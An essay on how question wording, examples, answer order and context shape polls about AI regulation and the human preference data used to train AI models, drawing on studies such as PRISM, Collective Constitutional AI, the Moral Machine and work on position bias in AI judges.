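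The first step is to decide which questions to include, preferably before seeing the results. A reasonable test is whether informed supporters and opponents of the policy would both accept the question as a fair description of it. Demand Progress's question might pass on its own, but it directly follows one about weapons and blackmail, so leaving it out is safer. Questions about other policies don't belong in the table. The AI Policy Institute's own range combines pre-release review with the choice between standards and no regulation, so part of that range reflects differences between the policies rather than the wording.

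The remaining results run from 65% to 89%. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 61% to 92%, based on margins of 4.2 points for the AI Policy Institute and 2.8 for Verasight. The spread reflects differences in the samples as well as the wording. To separate the two, a pollster would have to ask each question of a different random part of one sample.

An average would be less informative because it depends on how the results are weighted. The five results average 72%, but four of them come from one AI Policy Institute survey. Averaging those four first, and then averaging that figure with Verasight's result, gives 78%.

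A fair summary would be: "Between about two thirds and nine tenths of Americans support mandatory checks before powerful AI systems are released, depending on the question and the sample. At most 22% took the other side in any version of the question." The results support saying that most Americans favor such checks, but not that "nine in ten Americans" do, which is the figure a campaign would choose.

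The range covers only the questions already asked. A pollster who wants to test whether the majority persists under other wordings should add one version that names the drawback opponents take most seriously, such as losing ground to China, and another in which opponents write the description of the alternative. Adding versions makes each result less precise if the total sample stays the same. Dividing 1,000 people among four wordings raises the margin of error for each result from about 3 points to about 6.

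The same method puts support for a ban on systems more powerful than today's anywhere from 21% to 63% within a single survey. Because this range includes 50%, neither side can claim a majority without also saying what the ban was compared with.

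## What AI training can take from stated preferences

A legislator who reads six polls can check how each one worded its question. When a company trains an AI model on people's answers, the training data contain what people chose but rarely what they read just before choosing. Those choices help set the alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or rules that the model learns to follow.

Polls about AI can't supply a target for training. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot should help a student write a one-sided essay about abortion. Someone who dislikes AI might want chatbots to refuse more requests, or might just want them to make fewer mistakes. Researchers also can't infer people's attitudes toward AI from which chatbot answers they prefer, because someone can prefer one chatbot's answer to another's and still think chatbots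 are bad for society.

Participants who are asked how a chatbot should behave know that they are judging a chatbot, so what the word "AI" brings to mind matters less than it does in attitude surveys. They still see examples in the instructions, the prompts and the answers they compare.

### Choosing between answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

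*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, participants each held six conversations with chatbots and wrote their own prompts. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores.

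Participants saw no sample prompts, but the type of conversation they were instructed to have significantly affected which topics they raised. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two had to be about something controversial. For the conversations about something important, the instructions suggested work, religion, family, politics or culture.

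Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, creative, safe and so on. These ratings correlated only weakly with how they rated the same qualities when judging real answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain the mismatch. A chatbot trained on the survey answers could therefore differ from one trained on the same people's conversations. Kirk and colleagues released both sets of data.

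### Asking for rules

The other route is to ask the public what rules a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by the company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. At the time, the "constitution" Anthropic used to train its Claude models was a list of principles for choosing between possible responses. The researchers drew up a new list with the help of 1,002 American adults, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals.

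Participants began with 21 "seed statements" that the researchers supplied as examples, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without examples, people had often been confused and proposed rules outside the scope.

The 21 original examples may have affected the final result more than Huang and colleagues think. They consider a large effect unlikely because 275 statements remained after moderation and mainly the first few voters would have seen the examples. But the examples must have changed what people wrote, or the pilots wouldn't have gone so badly without them. Participants also had to vote on 30 statements (or on all of them, if there were fewer) before adding their own, so everyone who proposed a rule had just read other people's. The examples could have influenced the early proposals, and those could have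 influenced the later ones. To test this, researchers could start several groups with different examples and compare the rules they end up with.

The researchers sorted voters into two groups with different opinions and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

This scoring method favours rules that both groups like. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, which would have just missed the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off by accepting the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, rather than by deciding how much agreement a rule should have.

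The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution shared about half of its concepts with Anthropic's and put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine areas tested and did about equally well at language and maths. It also reflected the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants voted for impartiality, but that doesn't show they wanted a chatbot that declines to answer.

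OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that combined the two routes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts, and OpenAI used their rankings and explanations to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated three of the four answers to represent different realistic opinions. The fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

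A second model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If agreement means picking the same answer from a pair, guessing would produce 50%. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that OpenAI is still investing in.

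*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) is about AI policy rather than chatbot behaviour. The researchers asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities for each AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Participants could not allocate money to anything else.

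Each participant went through three processes, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with AI agents that played invented people. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued for their views in the same kind of discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. Their satisfaction ratings averaged 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. The study was a proof of concept, and its budgets didn't determine any real spending.

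The processes also changed what people wanted. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since no group filled in the budget twice without a process in between. But inconsistency wouldn't explain why budgets shifted significantly more when people joined in.

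### A choice model with a context term

A simple model shows what context can do to comparison data. Let v(A) and v(B) be how much a person values two answers, and let c be the push toward A from anything other than the answers themselves, such as their order on the screen or an example in the instructions. Then:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B) + c))

Without c, this is a standard way to model comparisons in AI training. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying idea as "noisily rational" choice, meaning that people usually pick the option they value more but make more mistakes when the two options are close in value.

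If people value the answers equally and c is 0.4, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 1 / 1.67, or about 60%, so indifferent people appear to prefer A.

| True difference in value, v(A) − v(B) | Share preferring A without context | Share preferring A when c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | 50% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 80% |

In the second row, people value B slightly more and the data still favour A.

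As in polls, collecting more data shrinks the margin of error but doesn't remove the effect. Going from 100 comparisons between equally good answers to 10,000 cuts the margin from about 10 points to 1, but the estimate converges on 60% when the true preference is 50%. A reward model that leaves out c will estimate, with very little uncertainty, that A is worth 0.4 more than B.

If c comes from A being shown first, developers can largely cancel it during data collection by showing B first in a random half of the comparisons. When people have no preference, the two halves give 60% and 40%, which average to 50%. When people do prefer one answer, the average slightly understates how much (72% instead of 73% in the last row).

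*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. It proves that standard methods combine judgements from different hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. Under this rule, adding a third option can change which of the first two ranks higher. Suppose that 60% of labellers read one example in their instructions and rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 40% read a different example and rank them B, C, A. If every pair comes up equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it wins 70% overall and ranks above A. Without C, A would have ranked first.

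The proposed remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting people's judgements, but they can't tell from it which context they should have used.

### Examples and order in labelling

The best evidence on examples in instructions comes from a different kind of task, in which workers wrote questions to test language models. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of such questions. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a pattern, such as the same opening words, and so did 61% of the questions workers then wrote. In one dataset about the duration of events, every example contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without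 showing examples, the patterns became much less common.

Giving workers more examples didn't reliably solve the problem. In several datasets with relatively long lists of examples, workers used a pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions. More examples would probably help only if they differed from each other.

People can copy the form of a question without changing their minds about which answer is better, so we can't use these figures to estimate c in preference data. The figures are more relevant to projects in which people write rules, as Huang and colleagues' participants did after reading examples that began "The AI should".

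*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites more direct evidence on order, from an experiment in which people labelled tweets for both hate speech and offensive language. Their answers depended on whether both questions were on one screen and on which question came first. People called 40.0% of the tweets offensive in one version of the task and 33.8% in another, a gap that may reflect the layout as well as the order. Earlier items can also affect answers. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that a text seemed more objective when it followed several very subjective ones. This is a contrast effect, though the evidence is only one person's impression.

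Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge answers, but the order of the answers affects these judges too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports a test in which AI judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. In 15.0% of comparisons, the judge both times chose the answer shown first, and in 4.2% it both times chose the one shown second. The effect was largest for two small, older models. The judges also tended to favour answers from related models, a bias that human labellers are unlikely to share.

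People don't always repeat their judgements, even when the order and instructions stay the same. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a participant in the PRISM data who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no real opinion. But PRISM participants saw up to four answers at once, so the ratings may have varied because a plain greeting looked worse next to a friendlier one.

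In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This suggests that inconsistency doesn't cancel out. But part of the link may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

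### The Moral Machine

Which answers a survey offers can matter more than their order. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. The results suggested that people wanted cars to save women before men, the young before the old and the rich before the poor.

Participants had no way to say that such things shouldn't count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) repeated a simpler version of the experiment with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave a random half the extra option of treating both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of those with the extra option chose to treat men and women equally.

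A reward model fitted to the forced choices would score saving women about 2 points higher than saving men (the natural logarithm of 0.877 / 0.123), five times the context term in the example above. But many of the 87.7% who chose to save women may have had only a slight preference, which they expressed because the question required a choice. In the choice model, near-unanimous choices imply a strong preference, and that inference would be a serious mistake here.

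In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's researchers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, object that the first two options said "kill" and the extra third option didn't, though it could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and on half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 points lower. Some of that drop may be due to the different sample. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender, while 53.1% wanted them to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it.

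Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who adjusted sliders after making their forced choices. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common position for gender and fitness. It was also the most common for social status, although the same users had favoured high-status people in their forced choices. For age, users still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment. The sliders started at an estimate of each user's preferences based on the forced choices, which could have kept some sliders away from the midpoint.

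So the two sides agree that people don't want cars to consider gender or status, but disagree about age. A manufacturer that trained its cars on the forced choices alone would have taught them to consider status.

### Averaging the context out

Many developers treat context as noise. This works when context affects different people in opposite directions, or when developers can balance it, as they can with order. They can also fairly say that nobody has shown how much harm other context effects do. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether removing inconsistent ratings would improve reward models.

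Averaging workers' answers doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as one caused by a common set of instructions. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random selection of examples from a large and varied pool. That would stop any single example from dominating, but the average would still depend on the pool. Showing each answer first exactly half of the time balances the effect of order, but there is no equivalent for examples because no selection of them is neutral. Pollsters have the same problem when they choose which uses to list in a definition of AI.

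Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even statistical models that give each labeller a separate error rate would treat a rating from someone with no opinion as weak evidence of an opinion. It would be better to leave that rating out, and to write a new question when a rating depends on a misleading one.

### Asking for considered values

If quick reactions are the problem, developers could ask people for more considered judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss aiming at informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer, but regard this as only a partial solution. OpenAI says that its participants judged behaviour without weighing trade-offs, and that future projects need to give people more context and time. Deliberative polls already give participants both when asking about policy.

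But any method of getting people to reflect also gives them a context that can affect their answers. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful some ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender were. Some of them first read a short scenario, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed their own experience of the topic with an AI interviewer. This group rated the posts as more harmful than the others did (3.12 against 2.78) and agreed with each other less.

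Munir and colleagues take the lower agreement as a sign that people were drawing on their own experiences instead of following a hint. That is plausible, but a hint that affected some people more than others could also have lowered agreement. The scenario was itself an example, and one about a flood or a chess club might have had a different effect. The researchers also picked posts that people were likely to interpret in different ways, so the effect on ordinary posts would probably be smaller.

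Supporters of reflection can reply that some influences are better than others. The position of an answer on a screen is no reason to prefer it, whereas remembering how a landlord once treated you may be a good reason to see harm in a post about migrants. To tell the difference, researchers could show people both their quick and their slow judgements and ask which they stand by. If people mostly chose the slow one, whichever scenario they had read, developers would have better grounds for training on it.

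### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target of AI training. In their view, people who label answers as helpful or harmless are judging whether an answer meets a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves, and the model should learn that standard. They argue that a chatbot should follow the norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. For instance, a chatbot shouldn't necessarily reproduce copyrighted stories just because most users might enjoy it.

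We still have to find out which norms people would agree on, usually by asking them, and their answers can depend on the wording, options and examples in the questions. Negotiation can also give people influence for reasons unrelated to how reasonable their views are. In Anthis and colleagues' simulations, agents had more influence over the final budget when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later.

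One advantage of written norms is that people can read them. A rule that cars should save women first would cause an outcry once published, while the same preference could go unnoticed in a reward model. But people who agree on a rule may still disagree with how a model applies it. The raters Huang and colleagues hired to compare their two models judged helpfulness and harmlessness, not whether the public's rules had worked as the public intended. OpenAI didn't show its final proposals to the participants whose rankings had led to them. In both projects, the developers could have shown the original participants the new rule and a few of the answers it produced, and asked whether this was what they had meant.
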